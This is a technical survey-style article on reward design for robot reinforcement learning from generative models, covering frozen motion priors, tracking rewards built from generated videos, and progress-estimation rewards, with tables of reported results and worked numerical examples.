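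$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{w}{3} \sum_{i \in \{8, 15, 22\}} \lVert \hat\epsilon_i - \epsilon_i \rVert^2\right),$$

where $i$ is the noise level on a scale of 50 and $w$ sets how quickly the reward falls. SMP also rescales the error at each level by its running average, so that no level dominates. With $w = 4$, an average rescaled error of 0.25 gives a reward of 0.37, and an error of 0.5 gives 0.14.

Usually a task reward specifies where the agent should go or what it should do, while SMP rewards natural movement. Developers can then use the same frozen model to train agents for many tasks. The model also generates the starting poses for practice episodes, so developers no longer need the original recordings.

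Mu and colleagues trained one model on recordings of running and reused it for three tasks: steering, reaching a target and dodging a ball. A second model, trained on three seconds of walking, jogging and running, served for a task in which the character must match a given speed. The table shows the task return on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Task reward only | AMP | Frozen AMP | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
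| Steering | 0.901 | 0.634 | 0.243 | 0.914 |
| Reaching a target | 0.615 | 0.737 | 0.101 | 0.793 |
| Dodging a ball | 0.277 | 0.233 | 0.204 | 0.733 |
| Matching a speed | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.158 | 0.918 |

"Frozen AMP" reuses a discriminator from an earlier AMP run without further training. In a separate test with 12 walking styles, the discriminator's accuracy fell as the new agent learned, which indicates that the agent was exploiting its mistakes. SMP's advantage over ordinary AMP is less certain, because AMP used the same reward weights for every task while SMP's varied by task. For dodging, SMP's style reward had twice the weight of the task reward.

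In another test, agents had to imitate six motions, each from a single clip, without a task reward. The average position error was 0.046 m for both SMP and AMP, 0.092 m for SMILING and 0.246 m for frozen AMP. A frozen model can therefore learn from one clip, despite NEAR's difficulties. SMILING did much worse than its 2024 results suggest. However, it was designed to match distributions of states, while this test measured how closely an agent followed a clip.

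### Natural motion at the wrong time

Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *FMP*, compared SMP with AMP on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. They used the Fréchet distance to measure how far the robot's motion was from recorded motion, scaled so that 1 is the typical distance between two sets of recordings. On a goal-reaching task, AMP scored 1.91 and SMP 5.84, compared with 233 for the task reward alone, so SMP's motion was close to the recordings, but not as close as AMP's. A frozen AMP discriminator from another task scored 316, which was worse than using no motion reward.

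FMP (flow-matching motion prior) adds noise to the robot's last 0.2 seconds of motion, then denoises it in four steps with a frozen flow model. The reward is higher when the robot's actual motion is closer to the denoised version. SMP's denoising error measures something similar, since it is proportional to the squared distance between the agent's motion and the model's one-step estimate of the clean motion. On the goal-reaching task, FMP scored 5.42, about the same as SMP.

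In tennis, the task reward covered only a brief period around the moment the racket should meet the ball, and robots trained on it alone hit 8% of balls. Adding any of the three motion rewards didn't help, because a well-formed swing looks natural even when no ball is near. The hit rate was 3% with AMP, 2% with SMP and 7% with FMP. When Cheng and colleagues also gave each motion model the contact point, the desired direction of the return and the time until contact, the rates rose to 59% with AMP, 80% with SMP and 81% with FMP.

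In *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026) learn which motions suit a situation from the agent's more successful attempts. They then train a small adapter on top of the frozen SMP model. This improved performance on all five tasks, but the adapter trains on the recorded motions while the agent practices, so developers still have to keep the recordings. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026) fits its reward to both the demonstrations and the current policy during training, instead of keeping the reward frozen.

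Agents trained with the frozen models also tend to lose variety. Mu and colleagues report that SMP agents can settle on a small subset of the recorded skills, especially with large datasets. We would expect this bias from the drawer example, because SMP has no second model to subtract the variance term. In tennis, some of the robots trained with FMP settled on the forehand even when told to play a backhand. Adding more noise reduced the problem, because with little noise the cleaned-up motion keeps whatever stroke the robot is already playing. On a scale where 0 means equal success with both strokes and 1 means success with only one, the imbalance was 0.24 with the most noise and 0.73 with the least.

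### Why these frozen models succeed

The best-supported explanation for SMP's success with denoising error is how it handles noise levels. Nearly pure noise is easy to predict whatever the motion, so the error depends heavily on the noise level. If the method picks one level at random for each reward, the reward varies largely by chance. Mu and colleagues scored the same clip 1,024 times and found that the variance of the error was 1.14 with a random level but only 0.00001 with the three fixed levels. Both versions drew fresh noise each time, so almost all the variation with a random level must have come from the choice of level.

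The effect on learning depended on the motion. For running, a random noise level gave a slightly lower position error than fixed levels (0.062 m versus 0.067 m). For a backflip, it gave a much higher error (0.195 m versus 0.069 m), and agents tended to stand still or fall backward. Training without rescaling the errors raised the average position error on three acrobatic motions from 0.057 m to 0.176 m. The exact noise levels mattered less, except that a noisier set raised the cartwheel's position error from 0.043 m to 0.172 m.

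Low-dimensional data probably helps, since a list of joint rotations contains no background or lighting. But DIFO's frozen variant also failed on most tasks that used body measurements, so low dimensionality can't be the whole explanation. SMP may also benefit from adding noise to all ten frames, because its network, unlike DIFO's, then has no clean frame to copy. No experiment has tested this difference on its own.

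SMP also had more favorable tasks than DIFO. An agent that moves like the recordings has mostly succeeded at walking or doing a backflip. For other goals, SMP usually had a task reward that discouraged standing around, whereas DIFO's agents had to navigate mazes and open doors using only the learned reward. Starting episodes from generated poses also helped SMP, because the agent began close to the recorded motion. In tests by Mu and colleagues, agents that started from a fixed default pose learned more slowly.

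### From body measurements to raw video

The experiments with SMILING, NEAR, SMP and FMP used measurements of bodies and objects, not pixels. *ExpertGen* (2026) applies SMP's formula to sequences of robot actions, which a demonstration video doesn't record. So none of this work tests whether fixed noise levels and rescaling would make a frozen video model's error a good reward. They would make the error less random, but it would still respond to a cluttered background or a change in lighting.

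SMILING compares single states, so with images it would need short clips to capture motion. It also averages over 500 noise samples each time it evaluates its cost function. Because it uses two models, this takes 1,000 network evaluations per state, which is practical with its one-hidden-layer networks but not with a large video generator.

The tennis experiments suggest a way to avoid modeling pixels. Cheng and colleagues reconstructed the players' movements from videos of 500 strokes and trained the motion model on those movements. For the drawer, the reconstruction would also have to include the drawer's position. SMP can handle objects represented this way. With a model of a person and a box together, its agent carried the box to the target in 99.7% of attempts. However, the agent also had a hand-written reward with separate terms for approaching, reaching for, lifting and carrying the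 box.

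## How do generated videos become tracking rewards?

A video model can also supply the demonstration. Given an image of the starting scene and a description of the task, it generates a video of the task being done from start to finish. Other software extracts a target for the agent to follow from the video, such as image features, an object's path or a body's pose. The agent earns a tracking reward for staying close to that target.

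The tracking reward measures the distance to one video sampled from the model, regardless of how likely the model was to generate it. Suppose 60% of a model's videos show an arm pushing the drawer front and 40% show it gripping the handle. If the one video it generates shows a grip, the tracking reward favors gripping for as long as the agent trains with that video, whereas a likelihood reward from the same model would favor pushing.

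If the model generates a new video for each episode, the result depends on whether the policy receives the video as input. A policy that sees each video and follows it perfectly will push 60% of the time and grip 40%, so it matches the model's distribution without an entropy term. A policy that doesn't see the video gets the most reward by always pushing, which is mode seeking again.

Tracking also avoids one of the main obstacles to using large models for likelihood rewards, which is having to run the model at every step. The large model runs once per video, and a much smaller network can do the comparing.

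### Tracking image features

*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, presented at CVPR 2026, introduces GenReward, which fine-tunes CogVideoX on robot recordings. CogVideoX is an open model that turns an image and text into a video. In the main experiments, the recordings come from the Bridge dataset and show a real robot, while the agent practices on simulated MetaWorld tasks. The generated video therefore shows a similar task in a scene that looks quite different from the agent's.

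GenReward computes two rewards from the generated video. For the video-level reward, it takes 16 evenly spaced frames from the generated video and 16 from the agent's recording, and encodes both with CogVideoX's compression network. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two encodings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

For the frame-level reward, CLIP picks the generated frame that best fits the task description, and this frame becomes the goal. Another network estimates how likely the agent is to reach the goal later if it takes a given action now. The full reward is

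$$r = \alpha\, r^{\text{video}} + \beta\, r^{\text{frame}} + r^{\text{env}},$$

where $r^{\text{env}}$ comes from the environment. In the main comparison, this was MetaWorld's dense, hand-written reward. The experiment therefore tests whether generated videos can improve on a reward that engineers have already written, and doesn't show that the videos could replace it.

The comparison covered five of the harder MetaWorld tasks, with episodes of 256 steps. Compared with the environment's reward alone, GenReward raised the return from 193 to 582 for picking an object out of a hole, from 398 to 822 for picking from a bin, and from 154 to 814 for placing an object on a shelf. It also outperformed Diffusion Reward, TADPoLe and RoboCLIP, which rewards an agent at the end of an episode if its video resembles a description or a demonstration. In the bin task, TADPoLe's agent never touched the puck,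 while Diffusion Reward's agent grasped it and carried it away from the target.

A second set of experiments used a different learning algorithm. The table gives returns for the first two tasks and success rates for the others. The environment's reward was dense in every task except the reaching task, which had a sparse reward for success.

| Task | Environment's reward alone | RoboCLIP | Diffusion Reward | GenReward |
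|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 640 ± 74 | 695 ± 94 | 28 ± 2 | 782 ± 110 |
| One-legged standing | 646 ± 161 | 589 ± 44 | 776 ± 58 | 821 ± 96 |
| Opening a door with a robot hand | 60 ± 20% | 70 ± 20% | 0% | 90 ± 10% |
| Reaching a point with an arm | 25 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% | 60 ± 10% | 85 ± 5% |

In the walking task, a real video gave a return of 784, about the same as a generated one. Other changes mattered more. Choosing the goal frame at random lowered the return to 663, and ignoring the agent's action in the frame-level reward lowered it to 435, well below the return from the environment's reward alone.

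*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* gives its video-level reward a weight of 0.01. This reward can't exceed 1 before weighting and arrives every 128 steps, so it adds at most 0.02 to the return of a 256-step episode, when returns are in the hundreds. The frame-level reward has an even smaller weight, 0.00001, but it may contribute more because its unweighted value has no fixed limit. Yet removing the video-level reward hurt performance in an ablation. The paper doesn't explain how such a small reward could matter so much, which makes it hard to credit the improvement to following the video.

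Chen and colleagues' TeViR is a stronger test because it doesn't use the environment's reward. From a starting image and an instruction, its video model generates a sequence of eight key frames for three camera views at once, so an arm that blocks one camera doesn't hide the object completely. A distance reward measures how closely the agent's current view matches a key frame, and a progress reward measures how far the agent has advanced through the sequence. Chen and colleagues report that average success increased by 49.1% on 11 MetaWorld tasks and by 29.0% on two real-robot tasks, for the same number of training steps.

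Both methods use video models trained on recordings of robots. *NIL* (Albaba, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an existing video model unchanged. It renders a simulated robot in its starting pose, removes the background, and generates one video of that robot walking. The reward measures how closely short clips of the simulated robot match the generated video, using features from a video-recognition network, and how much the robot's outlines in the two overlap. If each outline covers 1,000 pixels and they share 800, the overlap score is 800 divided by the 1,200 pixels they cover together, or 0.67.

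Albaba and colleagues report that their walking humanoids outperformed agents trained on motion-capture data. Their reward also includes hand-written penalties for high torques, jerky actions, sliding feet and a tilting torso. These penalties supply some of the knowledge of good walking that the video might lack. Another weakness of an outline is that it barely shows which leg is in front when viewed from the side.

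### Tracking an object

Closing a drawer requires the drawer to move in the right way, whatever the arm looks like, so *GENFLOWRL* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks the object. Its model generates only object flow, the paths that points on the object follow across the image. Since the flow doesn't include the arm, the model can learn from different robots and, in principle, from human hands.

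Yu and colleagues adapted AnimateDiff, the video model used by Video-TADPoLe, to generate flow. They fine-tuned it on 12,000 recordings of three kinds of robot. For the reward, they reduced the motion of 128 points on the object to an average shift and rotation since the first frame. Averaging removes much of the noise. If each point is off by about 10 pixels in a random direction, the average is off by about 0.9 pixels. Averaging doesn't help if the whole path drifts in one direction.

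The flow-matching reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t = 1 - \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{(\mathcal{T}^{\text{robot}}_t - \mathcal{T}^{\text{gen}}_t)^2}{C},\, 0,\, 1\right),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ contains the shift and rotation, $C$ sets how quickly the reward falls, and "clip" keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. This reward applies only after the robot reaches a first subgoal, such as grasping the object. Before that, the robot earns up to 0.25 for approaching the object, and it gets 0.25 for the subgoal itself. It then earns $0.25 + 0.75 R_t$ at each step and 1 when it completes the task. The environment supplies the gripper's distance from the object and the signals for the subgoal and completion, so the generated flow guides only the middle of the task.

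The first five of the ten test tasks compare GenFlowRL with Im2Flow2Act, a method that also follows object flow but learns by imitation, without trial and error. Both methods received either flow from a real demonstration or flow generated from an instruction:

| Task | Im2Flow2Act, real flow | Im2Flow2Act, generated flow | GenFlowRL, real flow | GenFlowRL, generated flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing a mug | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% |
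| Pouring | 95% | 85% | 100% | 95% |
| Opening a cabinet | 95% | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Folding cloth | 90% | 35% | 95% | 80% |
| Pivoting a peg against a wall | 60% | 45% | 90% | 85% |

Generated flow is clearly worse than real flow for folding cloth. Performance drops by 55 percentage points for the imitation method but only 15 for GenFlowRL. An agent that practices can find out which parts of a flawed plan work, and the completion reward signals when the cloth is actually folded.

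On the other five tasks, which come from MetaWorld, GenFlowRL learned more efficiently than VIPER, Diffusion Reward and the sparse reward alone. The baselines were competitive on easy tasks such as closing a door but did poorly on assembly. However, the methods differ in more than the quantity they track. GenFlowRL's policy also receives the next steps of the generated flow and the object's starting 3D position, and its reward includes the terms for approaching and grasping.

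The flow model had also trained on recordings of all ten test tasks. For MetaWorld, these recordings came from reinforcement learning agents that had already mastered the tasks, as in the VIPER experiments. Yu and colleagues checked on a real arm that the reward rose as the robot replayed movements matched to a person's demonstration, but they did not use the reward to train a real robot.

### What happens when the agent is late?

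A video specifies when things happen as well as what happens, so every tracking reward needs a rule for an agent that runs early or late. Take the flow-matching reward alone, and suppose the drawer front moves 60 pixels across the image as it closes. With $C = 1{,}600$, an error of 40 pixels or more earns nothing. The table shows the drawer's shift in pixels at five steps, with the reward in parentheses:

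| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated video | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 | |
| Agent one step late | 0 (1) | 0 (0.75) | 20 (0.75) | 40 (0.75) | 60 (1) | 4.25 |
| Agent two steps late | 0 (1) | 0 (0.75) | 0 (0) | 20 (0) | 40 (0.75) | 2.50 |
| Agent that never touches the drawer | 0 (1) | 0 (0.75) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1.75 |

The agent that runs two steps behind the video closes the drawer in the same way but loses half of the possible reward of 5. GenFlowRL also compares each step with the same step of the generated flow, and it limits episodes to 100 steps because the flow has 100 frames. Its agent sees the next steps of the flow, so it can learn to keep pace. A robot that is too slow for the generated motion can't catch up, but it still gets the completion reward if it closes the drawer in time.

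NIL also matches each video frame to a fixed number of simulation steps and gives all of those steps the same reward. A robot that walks well but half a stride behind the video could therefore lose reward throughout the episode.

A more lenient rule would compare the agent with the best-matching frame so far. In the table, both late agents would earn the full 5, because each position they pass through has already appeared in the video. But the agent that never touches the drawer would also earn 5, because it always matches the first frame.

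TeViR combines lenient matching with a reward for progress. Suppose key frames 2 to 4 show the gripper approaching the drawer, frame 5 shows contact, frames 6 and 7 show the push, and frame 8 shows the closed drawer. TeViR compares the agent only with frames it has already reached, and unlocks the next frame when the agent's view is similar enough to that frame. An agent that pauses in front of the drawer doesn't lose distance reward, but its progress stops at frame 4. It also can't skip contact and be compared directly with frame 8.

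GenReward compares evenly spaced frames, so it tolerates differences in speed between two complete performances. But it makes its first comparison halfway through the episode, when an agent that keeps pace with the video has done only half of the task. If the agent's 16 frames cover the episode so far, they end in the middle of the task while the video's frames run to the end, so the comparison favors an agent that works faster than the video.

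### Tracking a body

For walking, dancing or gesturing, the body's motion is the task. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Infinite Motion*, turn generated videos into behavior for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Their system, Uni-Mo, works in several steps:

1. A language model proposes movements, and a fine-tuned version of the video generator Wan2.2 produces videos of the robot performing them.
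2. A vision model locates parts of the robot's body in each frame.
3. An optimizer finds the joint angles and body positions that would put those parts in the same places in the image.
4. A policy learns to reproduce the recovered motion by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a separate policy for each motion.

The tracking reward is a weighted sum of terms. The largest weight, 3.0, goes to the positions of the body parts relative to the reference motion, with smaller weights for their orientations and velocities. Large penalties discourage the robot from colliding with itself or moving close to its joint limits. An episode ends early if the height of the body differs from the reference by more than 25 cm.

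The simulated robot completed 97.6% of the 7,488 recovered motions that passed checks on how well they matched their videos, with an average joint error of 3.4 degrees. A real Go2 attempted 392 of these motions five times each, with a 96.7% success rate. These are strong results for motions generated by a video model, but they exclude the motions that were filtered out. Only 68.1% of the recovered motions passed the checks, so about two-thirds of the candidates both passed and were completed in simulation. People also discarded videos that did not match their prompts. Success meant completing the motion without falling, so a clumsy performance could also count.

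*From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* uses a similar recovery process for people and humanoid robots, but its policy never trains on generated videos. The policy, GenMimic, learns to track motion-capture recordings and encounters generated motion only in tests. Its reward in *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) is

$$r = \exp\left(-\sum_j w_j \lVert p_j - p_j^{\text{goal}} \rVert^2 / \sigma^2\right),$$

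where $p_j$ is the position of a body part and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. The hands get more weight than the legs, whose recovered positions are less reliable. Suppose the robot's hand is 2 cm from its target and its foot is 20 cm away, with $\sigma = 20$ cm. Equal weights give a reward of 0.60. Weights of 0.9 for the hand and 0.1 for the foot give 0.90, so a bad target for the foot has much less influence on what the robot learns. In the experiments, weighting raised success on generated motions from 40.0% to 77.4%, and encouraging symmetrical behavior on the left and right raised it further to 86.8%.

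Those figures are for a policy that receives the simulator's exact state. A policy limited to what a real robot can sense succeeded 29.8% of the time, compared with 4.3% and 7.5% for two existing policies with the same limitation. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, gestures made while standing in place always succeeded. Success fell to 40% when the robot also had to step and 41% when it had to turn.

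Many other systems use generated videos as plans, without a tracking reward. UniPi and Vidar, for example, generate a video and use an inverse dynamics model to decode the robot's actions from it. The robot executes these actions without learning from its own attempts. *Unleashing Infinite Motion* also discusses systems that fall between these two approaches, including PhysWorld, which reconstructs an interactive physical scene from a generated video, and Gen2Real, which turns generated videos into robot behavior using physics-based optimization.

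### When the generated video is wrong

A tracking reward uses the generated video as its standard of good behavior, so errors in the video become errors in the reward. In *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World*, Deng, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested 25 video models on 650 robot scenes and found frequent faults, including floating robots, solid objects passing through each other, objects that moved without contact or appeared from nowhere, and grippers that changed shape.

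The best model, Wan 2.6, scored 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.723 on videos of four-legged robots and 0.546 on ordinary manipulation. CogVideoX-5B, the model behind GenReward, scored 0.256 overall and 0.116 on manipulation before any fine-tuning. These scores measure video quality, mostly as rated by AI judges, and are not success rates. Deng and colleagues found that ranking ten of the models by score gave almost the same order as people's rankings. Uni-Mo seems to have had one of the easier problems, since its base model, Wan2.2, scored 0.690 on four-legged robots and 0.381 on manipulation.

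How much an error in the video matters depends on what the reward tracks. Suppose the drawer in a generated video slides shut while the gripper is still 5 cm away. An agent rewarded for tracking the arm's pose can copy the video, stop 5 cm short and earn the full reward with the drawer still open. An agent rewarded for tracking the drawer has to find its own way to move it, so the missing contact in the video does little harm. But if the drawer in the video stops half open, this agent learns to leave it half open unless another reward corrects this.

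Two experiments added errors to the generated reference. When GenReward trained on videos in which objects jumped from place to place, its return on a pick-and-place task was 574, compared with 796 for normal generated videos and 454 for the environment's reward alone. The errors removed about two-thirds of the benefit, even though the agent still received the environment's reward. Yu and colleagues added noise to GenFlowRL's paths and shifted their endpoints. Strong random noise lowered success by at most five percentage points on any task. The largest shift did more harm, because averaging over points can't correct a path that leads to the wrong place. Success fell from 95% to 75% for pouring and from 80% to 65% for folding cloth.

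Changes in the robot's shape make it harder for software to recover a pose, because a real robot's limbs don't stretch. In Uni-Mo, 97.0% of the recovered motions looked similar enough to their videos when rendered again, but 29.8% of these failed a stricter test of whether the body parts lined up. Liu and colleagues added a training loss that penalizes frames in which the robot no longer looks like itself. On a ten-point scale, people rated the consistency of the robot's body at 4.64 for the original video model, 7.04 after ordinary fine-tuning on robot videos, and 7.30 with the new loss, so most of the improvement came from fine-tuning.

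Depth is another source of error, since a small robot near the camera can look the same as a large one far away. Uni-Mo avoids much of this ambiguity by using a known robot, a fixed camera and a known starting pose. However, this setup requires the robot to stay in view, so the dataset consists mainly of movements performed in place. GenFlowRL works in the two dimensions of the image, and Yu and colleagues expect it to have difficulty with rotations such as twisting off a lid. Closing a drawer seen straight from the front would also be a problem, because the drawer moves away from the camera and its average position in the image may hardly change.

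Even a consistent and accurately recovered motion may be impossible for the robot. The generated body may accelerate faster than the motors allow, or keep its balance in a pose where the real robot would fall. Reinforcement learning in a simulator partly addresses this, because the agent can only earn reward for motions that are possible under the simulated physics. It then learns the closest feasible motion it can find, but that motion might not do the task. Generated motions were still harder to track in the GenMimic experiments, where the policy with exact state information tracked 99.3% of the motion-capture recordings in its test set but 86.8% of the generated motions. The generated set also contained different movements, so poor video quality may not account for the whole gap.

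### Training video models to generate feasible motion

The video model itself can learn to avoid some of these errors. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards*, train a video generator by reinforcement learning with a method called EVA. The generator produces eight videos for each scene and instruction. A frozen inverse dynamics model decodes the robot's joint positions from each video, and EVA computes a reward from how the joints move:

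$$R = -\left(\lambda_j P_{\text{jerk}} + \lambda_a P_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_v P_{\text{speed limit}} + \lambda_\ell P_{\text{acc. limit}}\right).$$

The first two penalties discourage abrupt movement. The other two apply only when the robot exceeds its limits on speed or acceleration. Suppose a joint is at 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 radians in successive frames, 1/16 of a second apart. Its velocity is 1.6, then 4.8, then −1.6 radians per second. If the motor's speed limit is about 3.1 radians per second, the second movement exceeds it, and the sudden reversal adds a large penalty for acceleration. A steady turn of 0.1 radians per frame would incur no penalty.

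EVA improved the videos more than it improved the robot's success. People rated 210 videos from each model, and called a video perfect if the robot's motion and its contact with objects were plausible and the video followed the instruction and showed the task completed. The share of perfect videos rose from 68.1% to 83.8%. When a simulated robot executed the decoded actions on 21 tasks, average success rose from 45.8% to 52.3%. With an independently trained decoder that wasn't used in EVA's reward, success rose similarly, from 43.5% to 49.7%, so the generator hadn't merely learned to exploit one decoder.

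The robot still failed nearly half the time. The decoder is probably not the main cause, because its actions succeeded 89.5% of the time in a separate test, apparently on recorded demonstrations. But the robot did not practice the tasks in these experiments. An agent with a tracking reward could correct some of the errors by trial and error, and no one has tested whether EVA's videos would make better references for such an agent.

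EVA's reward also has the familiar weakness that a motionless arm gets the highest possible score. Wang and colleagues found that prolonged training produced high-reward videos that were nearly static or showed incorrect contact or even unrealistic robot shapes. They limit this with a KL penalty that keeps the generator close to the original model, and they stop training when the task progress shown in held-out examples stops improving. *PhyMotion* (2026) similarly trains a generator of videos of people, using a KL penalty and a reward that averages three scores for physical motion. Keeping the scores separate helps developers notice early if the generator starts exploiting one of them.

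A simpler remedy is to generate several videos and keep the best. On three tasks, choosing the highest-scoring of four videos from the original model raised success from 53.0% to 63.3%, close to the 65.0% that EVA achieved with a single video. This takes a lot of computation for a robot that must make a new plan every few seconds. A tracking reward needs much less, because one good video can be used throughout an agent's training.

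## How do generative rewards differ from progress rewards?

If the robot arm shuts the drawer with its elbow, a likelihood reward should be low because no demonstrator did that. A progress reward should still rise as it would for an ordinary push, because the drawer is closing. If the arm makes a perfect pushing motion one centimeter in front of the drawer, most of each frame matches the demonstrations, so a likelihood reward could be high even though the task hasn't advanced.

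The two kinds of reward should differ in this way, but in practice progress models also learn from images and can misjudge progress based on appearances. It therefore matters how they learn what counts as progress.

### Training a model to estimate progress

*VIP* (2022) is an early method that measures progress by comparing the scene with a goal image. It trains a network on a large, varied collection of human videos to turn each image into a vector. The distance between the current and goal vectors indicates how far the scene is from the goal. For the drawer task, the user would supply a picture of the shut drawer, and a shrinking distance would count as progress.

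Other methods learn from the order of frames and need no goal image. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, take frames $u$ and $v$ from an expert video of $T$ frames and train a network to predict the fraction of the video that separates them:

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v - u}{T - 1}.$$

In a video of 101 frames, the distance from frame 20 to frame 50 is 0.3, and the distance from frame 50 to frame 20 is −0.3. During practice, the agent's reward for each step is the predicted distance from the frame before it to the frame after it. The distance predictor's training favors pairs of nearby frames because the reward depends on small changes.

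The reversed pairs stand in for mistakes, which the expert videos don't contain. When Liu and colleagues removed the reversed pairs, performance dropped sharply on two tasks where the robot often fails to grasp an object, because the model rated failed grasps as partial successes.

But elapsed time is an imperfect measure of progress. One expert may reach the drawer after 20% of the video, while another stops to line up the gripper and reaches it after 50%. A model that predicts elapsed time from single frames would learn two different answers for the same scene. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists such plateaus in progress among the main weaknesses of current methods. *Yuheng* (2026) replaces elapsed time with labels for what the robot has accomplished, and compares the scene with key frames from a reference example.

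Some recent models also learn from labels and from failed attempts. Robometer, which builds on a vision-language model, uses more than a million recordings and combines elapsed-time labels with comparisons between attempts. It also learns from labels that mark success in individual frames, according to *ProcVLM* (2026). Comparisons are useful for failures because an annotator can say that one attempt went better than another without deciding whether a failed attempt was 40% or 50% complete.

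*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) divides each demonstration into subtasks, such as reaching a door handle and pulling the door. Its method, REDS, trains a reward that increases as the robot completes subtasks. An agent practices with the first version of the reward, and REDS then adds the agent's poor attempts to the training data.

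The table compares these methods with a likelihood reward such as VIPER's:

| | Likelihood reward | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How well the agent's frames fit the demonstrations | How near the scene is to completion |
| Data | Videos of good behavior | Videos of good behavior, often with goal images, labels or comparisons |
| Failed attempts | Of no use, since the model would learn to predict them | Useful as examples of low or negative progress |
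| Repeated steps | Can earn the same reward each time | Ambiguous if two stages of the task look alike |
| Reversed steps | Low reward if the model finds the motion unlikely | Negative reward if the model measures changes |
| Language | Optional; VIPER uses a task label | Most models take a written instruction |
| Computing cost | Depends on the size of the video model | Low for small image networks, high for large vision-language models |

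The entries for data and failed attempts describe a frozen likelihood model, and other generative rewards can differ. DIFO and other diffusion discriminators use the agent's failures, and TADPoLe needs a text description instead of demonstrations.

Repeated steps can make a progress model's estimates wrong even when the robot makes no mistakes. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that opens a drawer, puts an object inside and withdraws. The hand looks the same when reaching in, four steps from the end, as it does when withdrawing, one step from the end. A model that sees only one frame learns to predict the average, 2.5 steps. A short history of frames can separate the two cases, but it won't show how many objects a robot has already packed when it must pack several identical ones.

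### What a stalled agent earns

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the estimated progress in frame $x$, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. If the reward is the change in this estimate, the intermediate values cancel when we add up an episode:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)\right] = \Phi(x_T) - \Phi(x_0).$$

The sum of the progress rewards telescopes, so the total depends only on the first and last frames. An arm that stops with the drawer 40% shut and stays still for the next 50 steps earns nothing over those steps. If it opens the drawer again and pushes it back to 40% shut, the loss and the gain cancel.

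A likelihood reward has no such cancellation. In an invented example, each idle frame has a log-likelihood of −5 nats and each moving frame has −40, because motion makes more of the image hard to predict. Fifty idle frames then total −250 nats and 50 moving frames total −2,000, so idling scores 1,750 nats more.

Finishing the task doesn't make up the difference. An arm that shuts the drawer in 50 steps and then rests for 150 at −5 each gets −2,750 in total, whereas an arm that idles for all 200 steps gets −1,000. An exploration bonus or a success signal could outweigh this, and idle frames may be less likely if the demonstrators never paused. But Escontrela and colleagues saw robots that rarely moved in some early experiments.

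A progress model discourages stalling only if the reward is the change in its estimate. If the agent receives the estimate itself at every step, a robot arm that stops at 40% progress earns 0.4 × 50 = 20 over 50 steps of doing nothing. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, progress models most often output a score for the current state, so developers have to decide how to turn that score into a reward.

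Generative rewards can also use changes, as DiTaR does. When Li and colleagues duplicated video frames, DiTaR's reward fell by 21.1% on the Bridge dataset and 26.4% on their own robot videos, while VIPER's rose by 7.0% and 5.3%.

The cancellation is exact only when both terms come from the same function. TimeRewarder predicts each distance directly from a pair of frames, so the distances around a loop need not sum to zero. If a small movement toward the drawer scored 0.02 and the movement back scored −0.01, an agent could earn 0.01 each time it rocked back and forth. Training on both orders of each pair should reduce such errors, but only for frames similar to the experts' frames.

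Discounting also breaks the cancellation unless the formula accounts for it. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, uses $\gamma\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)$ for this reason. Adding this term to a task's reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so errors in the progress estimate can slow learning but can't make a bad policy optimal. Liu and colleagues describe their reward as closely related to shaping, but this guarantee doesn't cover predicted distances that fail to cancel.

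### Ending early and lingering

When an agent can affect how long an episode lasts, positive per-step rewards encourage it to prolong the episode and negative ones encourage it to end the episode, as DIFO and DRAIL illustrate.

VIPER's reward before the exploration bonus is never positive, because it is the logarithm of a probability of discrete tokens. A denoising error used as a penalty is never positive either. SMP's reward, the exponential of a negative error, is always positive. These signs follow from the formulas and carry no information about the task, but they can change which behavior earns the most. The numbers below are again invented:

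| Attempt | Steps | Reward per step | Total | Total after adding 10 to every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts the drawer, which ends the episode | 20 | −3 | −60 | 140 |
| Breaks the drawer, which ends the episode | 5 | −6 | −30 | 20 |
| Hovers until time runs out | 100 | −4 | −400 | 600 |

The agent does best by breaking the drawer under the original reward, and by hovering after we add 10 to the reward at each step. Shutting the drawer is not the best choice in either case, even though it has the highest reward per step.

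Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, work through a similar problem with GAIL's positive reward, $-\log(1 - D)$. Applied to the drawer, their example has the expert touch it and then shut it, which ends the episode. The agent touches it, backs away, touches it again and shuts it. An ideal discriminator gives $D = 0.5$ for each touch, 0 for backing away and 2/3 for shutting the drawer, so the rewards are 0.69, 0 and 1.10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour, so even an ideal discriminator gives the agent a reason not to copy the expert exactly.

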